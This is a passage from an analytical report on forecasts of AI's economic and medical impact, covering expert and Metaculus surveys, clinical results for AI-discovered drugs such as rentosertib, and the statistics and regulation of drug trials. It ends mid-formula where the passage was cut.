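Experts who disagree about the economy in 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what effects capable AI will have. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of a set of numbers into parts with different sources.

In an invented example, two economists both think that slow and rapid AI progress are equally likely. Anna expects growth of 1.5% in the slow scenario and 2% in the rapid one, while Ben expects 2.5% and 6%. The four forecasts have an average of 3% and a variance of 3.125. If both economists knew how fast AI would advance, the variance between their forecasts would be 0.25 in the slow scenario and 4 in the rapid one, an average of 2.125. About two-thirds of the original variance would therefore remain.

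Karger and colleagues report a similar result for long-run outcomes. Beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI explained most of the experts' disagreement, and beliefs about the pace of AI progress explained less. Experts disagreed much more within groups, such as economists or AI company staff, than between them. The finding about beliefs contradicts a common assumption that people who are sceptical about growth are mostly sceptical about the technology. If the same is true in medicine, better AI test scores will not resolve the disagreement between people who expect many cures and people who expect few.

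The scenarios end in 2030, but the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who agree about 2030 may disagree about how much further AI will advance in the next twenty years, and the decomposition counts this as a disagreement about effects. Each scenario also covers a range of possible systems, so two economists may imagine different levels of capability under the same scenario. The true share of disagreement that comes from beliefs about capability is therefore probably larger than the calculated share, though nobody knows by how much.

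METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. METR ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed about what METR's measurements implied, with some thinking that AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy and others doubting it.

### A scenario question that went wrong

Before Karger and colleagues published their survey, the expert panel had used similar scenarios. The institute asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world in 2030 would look most like each scenario, but the experts had not been asked for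 that estimate.

The institute asked in this way because nobody can measure "general AI progress" directly, whereas a vote on a fixed date gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. But a predicted vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote doesn't think it has a 23% chance of winning the election, and an expert who feels sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks it almost impossible that most of them will.

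The expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress only if the panel would be unanimous in 2030. The share would then be either 0 or 100%, and its average over all possible futures would equal the chance of it being 100%. After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had talked to the institute about the error, published a full account of it. The correction did not change the data, but they can no longer be read as anyone's probability of rapid progress.

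Critics also objected that even the slow scenario described a good deal of progress, and that respondents had no lower option. The institute had told them to pick the best match, so anyone who expected AI to stand still would also have picked "slow". Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while others found that hard to believe. People who disagree that much about the present can mean different things by the same answer about 2030.

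For spillover, the larger problem is that each scenario combines progress in software, research and robotics. A respondent who expects AI to outperform every freelance programmer by 2030 while robots still struggle with dishwashers has to choose one scenario for a world that fits two. The pace of slower fields is most uncertain in such an uneven world. Karger and colleagues asked respondents for their own probabilities, which avoids the confusion with vote shares, but their scenarios combine these areas in the same way.

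### Five years after AGI

Metaculus has the most direct questions about what AGI would do to other fields. It opened *Five Years After AGI*, an experimental series of 33 questions, in July 2024. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This excludes the worst futures from the forecasts, although the 168 people who answered a separate question on extinction put its chance at only 1%.

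The table gives the most relevant figures. Those for life extension and energy date from late 2025, and the rest from around mid-2026.

| Five years after AGI | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension is widely available | 65% | – | 88 |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | – | 85 |
| World economic growth, per year | 7.41% | 3.38 to 11.6% | 35 |
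| World energy use, terawatt-hours a year | 422,000 | 243,000 to 967,000 | 28 |
| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people a year | 70.7 | 40.9 to 103 | 14 |

These questions have few forecasters compared with the 1,900 on Metaculus' question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A small crowd's median can move a long way without much happening in the world. In January 2025, 49 forecasters gave a 35% chance on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024). By November, the figure was 65%, with 88 forecasters. Medicine did not change nearly that much in ten months, so the shift probably came from new participants or from people picturing a more capable AGI than before. The answer also depends on how much extra life counts as "radical" and how many people need access before a treatment is "widely available".

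Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption* (2024) had a steadier median, at 425,000 terawatt-hours with 19 forecasters and 422,000 with 28. Both figures are more than double the world's current use of a little under 200,000 a year. But the upper end of the middle half of forecasts fell from 1.65 million to 967,000. The later figure is listed beside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be* (2024), another question in the series. In August 2025 the energy question had no comments, so the forecasters' reasons were unavailable. Experts on the institute's panel wrote an average of 92 words to explain each forecast.

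Metaculus scheduled the energy question to close in January 2036, which leaves room for a five-year wait after AGI only if AGI arrives before 2031. The platform's median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, so nearly half of the forecast probability falls too late. Metaculus can extend the deadline, but if forecasters take it literally, their forecasts will assume early AGI and whatever else tends to come with it.

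Answers to the life extension question are also hard to compare, because its date depends on when AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and 2050 as the likely year if it did. Five years after AGI is therefore 2035 for a typical Metaculus forecaster and 2055 for a typical panellist. The panellist's answer would include twenty more years of ordinary medical progress unrelated to AGI.

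Forecasts with a fixed date provide a check on such figures. In Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), 104 forecasters gave a 58% chance that treatments would lengthen average lifespans by at least 25 years. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2062 and a 65% chance that radical life extension follows within five years. This route alone gives 0.9 × 0.65, or 58.5%, which is already about equal to the Metaculus forecast without counting treatments that take longer than five years or arrive without AGI. The two forecasts are consistent only if the 2067 question has a stricter standard. It may well, since proving a gain of 25 years could itself take decades.

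The forecasts for infectious disease and life extension are also hard to reconcile. The 14 people who answered the question about infections expect 70.7 deaths per 100,000 five years after AGI, or about 6.2 million deaths a year at the population of 8.79 billion that Metaculus forecasters expect by then. A different group of 88 people thinks radical life extension will probably be widely available at the same point. The infection forecasters also seem to expect much less progress than Amodei, at least by the early end of his range, even though existing drugs and vaccines already prevent many such deaths where people can get them. He expects reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infections within five to ten years of powerful AI.

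Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) is about when a country's life expectancy will rise by at least a year every year. Its 142 forecasters predicted May 2054. They also gave a 92% chance that superintelligent AI would come first, if either happened by 2300. This doesn't show that one would cause the other, since a technology expected in the 2030s will usually precede one expected in the 2050s whether or not they are connected.

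Metaculus forecasters expect the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, in early 2030. On these medians, a country's life expectancy would start to rise by a year every year only about 24 years after superintelligence. This delay can be consistent with a 65% chance that treatments are widely available within five years of AGI, because a treatment can be on sale long before most older people have taken it and lived long enough to change the statistics.

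## What AI-discovered drugs have shown in patients

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, 2026), prepared for that year's meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, reports that 63 companies had put 117 drugs that AI helped to develop into human trials by 1 December 2025. Sixty of these had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). These counts don't measure success rates, because a drug can complete a phase and fail it, and many of the 117 haven't been in trials long enough to finish Phase II.

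A few AI-discovered drugs have reached Phase III or FDA review. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate:Biomedicines, started Phase III in December 2025, in a programme of about 1,600 patients. Rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, followed in September 2026, and the psoriasis pill zasocitinib is awaiting an FDA decision. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list, in November 2026.

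Other counts are higher and harder to compare. IntuitionLabs cites a tracker that listed 173 AI-designed drugs in trials in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But Boston Consulting Group, in an earlier study, counted 67 in 2023. The number has therefore grown about sevenfold or about two and a half times, depending on which 2023 count is right.

### Has any regulator approved one?

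China's drug regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19, around the start of September 2026, according to Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026). Its developers, Westlake University and its partners, describe the drug as AI-assisted.

The team started with about 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA tag that identifies it. A chemical screen picked out more than 100, and AI cut these to nine within days by discarding likely false positives. Six of the nine were highly active. The researchers chose one and spent two years improving it. It took three and a half years to get from finding the molecule to finishing the trials, so everything except the improvement work took only about 18 months. COVID-19 trials can be quick because most patients recover or get worse within weeks.

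AI's clearest contribution to Mprosevir was a few days of sorting in the middle of a project that depended mostly on chemistry, though Canal 26 reports that the team also used AI in the animal and human studies. Whether Mprosevir counts as an "AI-discovered drug" depends on the definition. The term has no legal meaning, and the FDA doesn't record how companies find their drugs. Even zasocitinib's label is in dispute, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Under a loose definition, the first approval has already happened, but the strictest definition covers only drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The first approval of that kind may have to wait for rentosertib, whose main results are due in late 2029.

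### Good results in Phase I, ordinary ones in Phase II

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the first study of success rates for AI-discovered drugs. They went through the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with Phase I results, 21 (87.5%) had succeeded, and of the ten with Phase II results, four (40%) had, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of the field. Sertkaya and Berger's averages for all drugs are 60.2% in Phase I and 35.9% in Phase II.

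Later data show a similar pattern with a smaller lead. Roland reports that AI-assisted drugs at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time in the most recent three-year window, well ahead of comparable drugs. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse. Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, also reported in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs.

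Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and whether enough of it reaches the blood and stays there. Phase II tests whether acting on the molecule's target makes patients better, so a drug can do well in Phase I and still be useless. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, concludes that AI is good at producing molecules with good drug-like properties but has not yet reduced the risk of being wrong about the biology.

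Better Phase I results still have some value. Roland points out that the AI-assisted drugs did not fail more often in Phase II, as they should have if they had passed Phase I only because companies were pushing weak candidates forward. If the Phase I pass rate rose from 60.2% to 75% and the later rates stayed at Sertkaya and Berger's averages, a drug entering trials would have a 15.6% chance of approval instead of 12.5%. The same number of candidates would then yield about a quarter more medicines. That gain would be useful, but doubling the Phase II rate would double the number of medicines.

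Even the Phase I lead may partly reflect which drugs the companies chose. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's breakdown supports this, since the largest group of drugs in his data used AI to design a molecule for a known target. The 2024 study also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and a drug that people already take is likely to pass a safety test. AI design does not guarantee safety, however. The software company Schrödinger stopped its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it was linked to two deaths in Phase I.

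The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 68% to 97% in Phase I, based on 21 successes out of 24, and 12% to 74% in Phase II, based on four out of ten. The Phase II range includes rates far below and far above the industry's. Still, the Phase II result makes a doubling of the industry's rate unlikely, because if AI-discovered drugs really passed 72% of the time, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing four or fewer successes in ten.

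A smaller improvement will take years to detect. Analysts would need results from about 95 AI-discovered drugs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true Phase II success rate of 50% from the industry's 36%, but only eight had completed Phase II by the end of 2025. The drugs in these figures also came from AI tools from several years ago, so their results can't show how well drugs designed with 2026 models will do.

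### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a fatal disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software analysed several kinds of molecular data from patients' tissue and identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had yet targeted in this disease. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, another part of the software then generated and refined molecules to block it. The company says that this took under 18 months and that the first human trial began less than 30 months after the search for a target started. Haque and colleagues found that AI companies as a group were much slower, taking a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase I trial, although that includes time spent hiring staff and building software.

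In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, measured by the share of patients with at least one adverse event. That share was similar in all four groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the disease gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, the highest daily dose, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

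A rise is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 people. The uncertainty range for the 98.4 figure is 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. If the placebo figure was equally uncertain, the gap of about 119 millilitres between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 124 either way, so chance could just about explain it. Patients who were not taking one of the standard drugs for the disease gained even more, 187.8 millilitres, but they were only part of an already small group.

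The drug was also harder to tolerate than the headline safety result suggests. In the high-dose group, 67% of patients finished the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease. Dropouts can also distort a trial's averages, for instance if the patients who felt worst left and their later measurements are missing.

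Companies often follow a trial like this with a larger Phase II trial to settle the dose and check whether the effect is real. Insilico decided to skip that step in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time, but the Phase III trial will have to answer questions that a cheaper trial could have answered. About two-thirds of drugs pass Phase III, according to Sertkaya and Berger's figures, but many of those had first completed a full Phase II, so rentosertib's chance is probably lower.

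The Phase III trial, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July, will treat more than four times as many patients as the earlier trial, for more than four times as long. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that the drug will be the only one of its kind if it beats standard treatment and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

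Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021, so its main Phase III results will arrive about eight years after the first human trial. That is longer than the seven years that Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply from first human trial to approval. AI may have saved several years before the trials began, but it has not made the trials faster.

### A signal that faded

Recursion tested its drug REC-994 in people with cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. As with rentosertib, the Phase II trial mainly tested safety, and a secondary measure was encouraging. Brain scans hinted at smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose.

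Longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement. Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a review of the field's clinical failures, attributes the decision partly to the drug's limited effect. Patients tolerated REC-994, as they tend to tolerate AI-discovered drugs.

Small trials often produce hopeful secondary results by luck, because researchers measure several things at several doses. Rentosertib's result may be real, since patients on the highest dose gained air volume while the placebo group lost it. But the REC-994 case is a reason to wait for the larger trial before treating rentosertib's result as evidence that AI can choose targets.

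### Eroom's law and predictive validity

Drug approvals per research dollar have fallen 80-fold since 1950, a trend known as Eroom's law. Jack Scannell and three colleagues, who described it in 2012, offered several explanations. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators become stricter after each safety scandal and rarely relax. Companies may have spent too freely while profits were high, and may have put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against isolated proteins. Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, suggest more cheerfully that medicine has already dealt with many of the worst problems in rich countries, through antibiotics, childhood vaccines and statins, and that the remaining ones are harder.

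Scannell has since put most weight on predictive validity, or how well a laboratory model predicts results in people. Researchers can't test thousands of molecules on patients, so they rank the molecules using a stand-in, such as cells in a dish or a mouse with an implanted tumour. One measure of the stand-in's quality is the correlation r between molecules' laboratory scores and their true value to patients. The laboratory ranking is perfect at r = 1 and no better than chance at r = 0.

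Suppose that scores and true values both follow bell curves and that a company tests N molecules and develops the one with the highest score. On average, the true value of the winner is:

value of the winner = r × M(N)

M(N) is the average top score among N molecules, in standard deviations above the mean. It rises slowly, from about 2.5 for 100 molecules to 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. The table gives the top-scoring molecule's average value to patients, also in standard deviations above the average molecule.

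| Predictive validity (r) | 100 molecules tested | 10,000 tested | 1,000,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 2.92 |

A company that tests 100 molecules with a model at r = 0.4 ends up with a slightly better drug than one that tests a million with a model at r = 0.2. If the industry moved to less predictive models over the decades when screening became hundreds of times cheaper, that alone could explain why the yield of new drugs fell. Scannell thinks this shift happens almost automatically, because a good laboratory model leads to good drugs, and researchers then turn to diseases that still lack good drugs, where the models are poor.

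So far AI has mainly raised N, the number of molecules chemists can consider. They can now search billions for the ones that bind best to a chosen protein. But if that protein has nothing to do with the disease, the correlation r between binding strength and benefit is zero, and the best binder among a billion molecules is no more likely to help patients than one picked at random.

Exscientia, the company that designed DSP-1181, ran into this problem with a cancer drug that blocked a protein called A2A. It stopped the programme after a competitor's results suggested that the approach had limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. A more elegant molecule would not have helped if the target itself was a poor choice. Lack of benefit is the most common reason for failure in drug development generally, accounting for 40 to 50% of failures, compared with about 30% for side effects and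 10 to 15% for problems with how the body absorbs or removes the drug, according to the newsletter bearablylight, in *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Trefethen describes two views of AI and medicine whose holders rarely talk to each other. Many of his friends in San Francisco think that the body is knowable, that science has been short of brilliant minds, and that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would soon work out which few experiments to run. Working scientists and drug developers more often think that the main obstacles lie outside discovery. Drugs have unforeseen side effects, trials are expensive, new kinds of medicine are hard to manufacture, and health systems often fail to get treatments to the people who need them. Trefethen has some sympathy for both views. He is hopeful that AI will find new uses for old drugs,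 which are already cheap to make, but asks whether it will have access to the case reports and doctors' notes that contain the clues.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues against the first view in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She argues that medicine has already had an explosion of knowledge, yet new drug approvals stayed flat. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, she said there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was 20% when her father had it and 21.9% fourteen years later.

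Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. More papers on a misleading mouse model would raise the publication count without adding understanding. The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s, though at a much higher cost. Oesophageal cancer is also among the hardest cancers to treat. Death rates across all cancers have fallen steadily, as Amodei points out, though less smoking and earlier detection account for part of the decline.

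Her explanation of where AI works fits the trial results better. She argues that AI does well where a field has complete rules, as in chess, or plenty of good data. Chemists have large libraries of compounds already known to be safe or harmful in people, so AI can learn to predict whether a new one will be toxic. There is no comparable library of targets known to cure Alzheimer's disease. If she is right, AI-discovered drugs should do well in Phase I and no better than others in Phase II, as they have so far.

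Javorsky also objects to the cost. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private investors will put into superintelligence in 2026. Most of that money probably would not have gone to medicine otherwise, which weakens the comparison. But she may be right that some investors have moved from biotechnology to AI, since funding for young biotech firms has been weak.

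The AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, but in *F Cancer* he says he thinks she underrates the help that better algorithms would give. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that general AI models aren't particularly good at biology and chemistry questions because they learned from human language. Marcus therefore expects progress against cancer to need both the institutional changes Javorsky wants and a kind of AI that reasons better about chemistry and biology.

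### Could models trained on human data choose better targets?

Optimists agree that target choice is the weak point but argue that AI could improve it by learning from human data instead of mouse data, which would raise r in the table. Some evidence from before the current wave of AI supports them. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were more than twice as likely to get from Phase I to approval when human genetic studies had already linked their target to the disease. People who carry an unusual version of a gene are in effect a natural experiment on that gene, and AI could search for such cases much more thoroughly than researchers have.

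Dattani's example of a schizophrenia drug also shows the value of evidence from people. In the 1990s researchers tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. It hardly slowed patients' mental decline but reduced their hallucinations and delusions. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Other researchers later worked out that it was acting on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and paired it with a second drug that blocks the effect outside the brain. Regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. An AI system with access to the old trial records might have suggested the combination sooner, although people would still have had to test it.

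Companies have already used patients' tissue to choose drug targets, including those of rentosertib and VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS from the California company Verge Genomics. VRG50635 was meant to help cells clear their waste, and Verge expected a blood marker of nerve damage to fall as a result. The marker rose in the trial, according to the company's own account, which IntuitionLabs cites, and the drug failed. One failure and one undecided case are too few to judge the method, but they suggest that patient data alone are not enough. A tissue sample records a single moment, often late in the disease, so a protein that is unusually active in it may be a cause of the illness or a result of it.

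Better data will be slow to arrive, according to a 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had built over about 50 years. No comparable dataset exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. To learn why a tumour stopped responding to a drug, researchers can take a sample, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so they can't watch the same cells change. Old laboratory records are often incomplete or in formats that are hard to combine.

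More capable AI could learn more from the same records, and it might combine genetic data, medical histories and past trials in ways that people haven't tried. But the essay argues that a model can't simulate how a disease develops if nobody has recorded it inside a living body. Javorsky goes further and says that simulating even a minute of one person's biology from physics would be infeasible even if graphics chips covered the whole Earth. Optimists don't need that level of detail, since a model that predicted which of two drug targets was more likely to help would still be valuable.

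New companies are producing the missing data. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology for the firm Playground Global, told Transformer that he prefers companies that have found their own way to create a good data set where none exists. Some use robots to run controlled tests on hundreds of tissue samples at once. This could raise r for diseases in which the samples behave much as tissue does in the body, but it helps less where the important result is how long someone lives. Jacob Kimmel, a co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, said there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan.

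The results so far can't settle the argument, because developers of most of the AI-assisted drugs that have finished Phase II used AI to design the molecule, not to choose the target. A fairer test of the optimists' claim would compare Phase II results for AI-chosen targets with those for other new targets. Only eight AI-assisted drugs had finished Phase II by the end of 2025, too few to make that comparison.

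## Clinical trials and regulation

Even if AI learns to choose good drug targets, companies will still have to show in trials that the drugs work. How long that would take came into dispute in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, then asked Amodei to suppose that trials took a year. In Patel's transcript, Amodei says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". In her reply, Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, attributed Patel's one-year figure to Amodei. The figure is close to his view, since he expects very effective drugs to get through in about a year.

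Teslo objects that a better drug is more likely to succeed in a trial but doesn't make the trial faster, because a trial's speed depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results. The arithmetic of trials supports her, but it also partly supports Amodei, because a drug with a larger effect needs a shorter trial. Teslo concedes this only in a footnote about trials that stop early.

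### How many events a trial needs

Many large trials run until a set number of patients have had the event that the drug should prevent, such as a heart attack, a fracture or death. Statisticians calculate the number with a standard formula:

events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the event rate among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those not on it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The 4 applies when half the patients take the drug and half take a placebo. A trial of a drug that cuts the event rate by 30%, an HR of 0.7, needs about 247 events, while a trial of one that cuts it by 70% needs about 22.

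Suppose 10,000 patients join on the same day and 2% of untreated patients have an event each year. The 5,000 on placebo have 100 events a year. At an HR of 0.7, the 5,000 treated patients have 70, so the trial collects its 247 events in about 17 months. At an HR of 0.3, the two groups have 130 events a year, and the trial needs two months. The last column of the table assumes instead that patients join at a steady rate over two years.

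| Cut in event rate | HR | Events needed | Months, if all join at once | Months, if they join over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 630 | 42 | 54 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 247 | 17 | 29 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66 | 5 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 22 | 2 | 10 |

The formula doesn't include how confident a company is that its drug works. A company that is 99% sure its drug cuts fractures by 30% needs the same 247 events as one that is 50% sure. If AI only made companies more confident, they would run fewer failed trials, but each successful trial would take as long as before. AI would have to find drugs with much larger effects to shorten trials, and so far AI-discovered drugs have done no better than others in Phase II.

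A trial can stop early even if the company didn't know in advance that its drug was unusually strong. Suppose the company plans for 247 events and the true hazard ratio turns out to be 0.3. After 62 events, about six months in if everyone joined at once, an independent committee reviewing the data would see about 48 events on placebo and 14 on the drug. Chance alone would produce so uneven a split in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, so the committee could recommend stopping.

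Companies can also shorten a trial by enrolling more patients. With about 14,500 patients instead of 10,000, the trial at an HR of 0.7 would take 12 months instead of 17, again if everyone joined at once. At Sertkaya and Berger's average of $53,000 per patient, the extra patients would cost roughly $240 million.

Good drugs make later drugs harder to test, though. Suppose a new drug halves the event rate compared with no treatment. A trial against a placebo needs 66 events, which take five months. If doctors already have a drug that cuts the rate by 30%, it may be unethical to give anyone a placebo, and the new drug has to beat the old one. The hazard ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, and the trial needs 277 events. Events also happen more slowly because every patient is on a working drug, so a trial with the same 10,000 people would take about 28 months. If AI quickly produced several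 good drugs for a disease, trials of later ones could take longer than trials of the first.

### Recruitment, late harms and lasting benefit

Recruitment time alone removes much of the speed gained from a stronger drug. The trial at a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.3 is more than eight times faster than the one at 0.7 when everyone joins at once, but only three times faster when patients take two years to join.

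Safety is a harder limit, because the number of patients needed to find a side effect doesn't fall when the drug works better. Statisticians use the "rule of three" for rare harms. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true risk is probably below 3 in n. The largest risk p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. To rule out a harm that strikes 1 patient in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 people on the drug, or 6,000 in a trial that gives half of them a placebo.

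The trial that finished in 10 months would have enrolled only about 4,100 patients, half of them on the drug. It could rule out harms more common than about 1 in 700. Patients on the drug would have taken it for five months on average, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about harms that develop in the second year.

Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its efficacy goals, but the company abandoned it after a later safety analysis found an increased risk of stroke. The programme lasted 12 years, enrolled more than 16,000 women and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a series by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

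Harms that many patients would suffer anyway, such as stroke, take even more data to detect than the rule of three implies. Suppose 1% of patients have a stroke each year without the drug, and the drug raises that rate by 30%. The event formula then requires about 456 strokes, which a trial of 16,000 people would take two and a half years to record, even if the drug were very good at preventing fractures.

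A drug's benefit can also fade, as the apparent effect of Recursion's REC-994 did on longer follow-up. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press thought such worries would matter less for a drug designed by AI as capable as Amodei imagines. The reader argued that if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy by every available measure after a few months, regulators would probably not need a 15-year cycle of studies.

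Several of Amodei's predictions concern prevention, where patients feel well at the start, so a treatment's benefit takes longer to see than it does in people who are visibly ill. Someone who takes a pill at 55 to avoid Alzheimer's disease at 75 will seem healthy a few months later whether or not the pill works. Ageing is the extreme case, and Teslo expects that proving that a treatment extends life would require following large numbers of people for decades.

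### Good drugs that nobody tests

Teslo's best evidence that success and speed are separate comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries imitates the disease unusually well, and the rats' response to a drug reliably predicts the response in people. As a result, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III, compared with 57.8% of drugs for all diseases. Companies already know fairly well which osteoporosis drugs will work, which is close to what optimists hope AI will make possible in the rest of medicine.

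Yet Teslo counts only two candidates in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

A higher success rate would do little to lower the cost of each successful trial. At a success rate of 83.7%, a company that spends $500 million per trial pays about $600 million for each success. If AI made success certain, the cost would fall to $500 million, a saving of 16%. These trials are expensive because they need so many people. Their cost per patient, $50,000 to $60,000, is close to the average for all Phase III trials.

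Investors might hesitate to fund another osteoporosis drug even if the trial were cheap, because doctors underuse the effective drugs that already exist. The Institute for Progress reports that fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture get treatment. It attributes the limited use of romosozumab, the newest drug, approved in 2019, to its cost, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks.

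Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found a similar pattern across a much larger field. The FDA accepted quick substitute measures of benefit for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half in solid tumours, and private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises research spending by 7 to 23%. Slow trials therefore affect which diseases companies work on, and AI might widen the gap by sending many good drug candidates towards diseases whose trials give quick results.

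### Twelve years to approve a measurement

A surrogate endpoint is a quickly measured marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which doctors have measured routinely since the 1980s. In 2013 a group of academics started the SABRE project to prove that drugs that raise bone density also prevent fractures. They needed no new experiments, because almost every osteoporosis trial had already recorded both density and fractures.

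Even so, the work took 12 years. About 15 companies held the data, some through mergers or licences, and the team had to trace each set and negotiate for it. ASBMR, a bone-research society, reports in *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint* that the team eventually gathered 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients. The team had only about $2 million over those years and once took money from the National Dairy Council. No company had much reason to pay, since its competitors could use the result for free.

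By 2018 the team had finished its analysis and sent the FDA a first letter. The agency accepted a full plan in 2022 and promised a decision by January 2025, but did not give it until 19 December 2025. In July 2025, before making the general decision, it let one company, Entera Bio, use bone density in its Phase III trial. Even if AI had gathered and analysed the data in a week, it would not have shortened the seven years after the first letter. The Institute for Progress thinks a newly discovered marker, for which researchers would first have to collect the data, could take several decades under the present system.

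The gain should be large, however. The Institute expects a trial that measures bone density to need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million, at least 80% less than a fracture trial. A trial that counts fractures learns little from the many patients who never have one, while a density scan gives a useful number for everybody. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

patients per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

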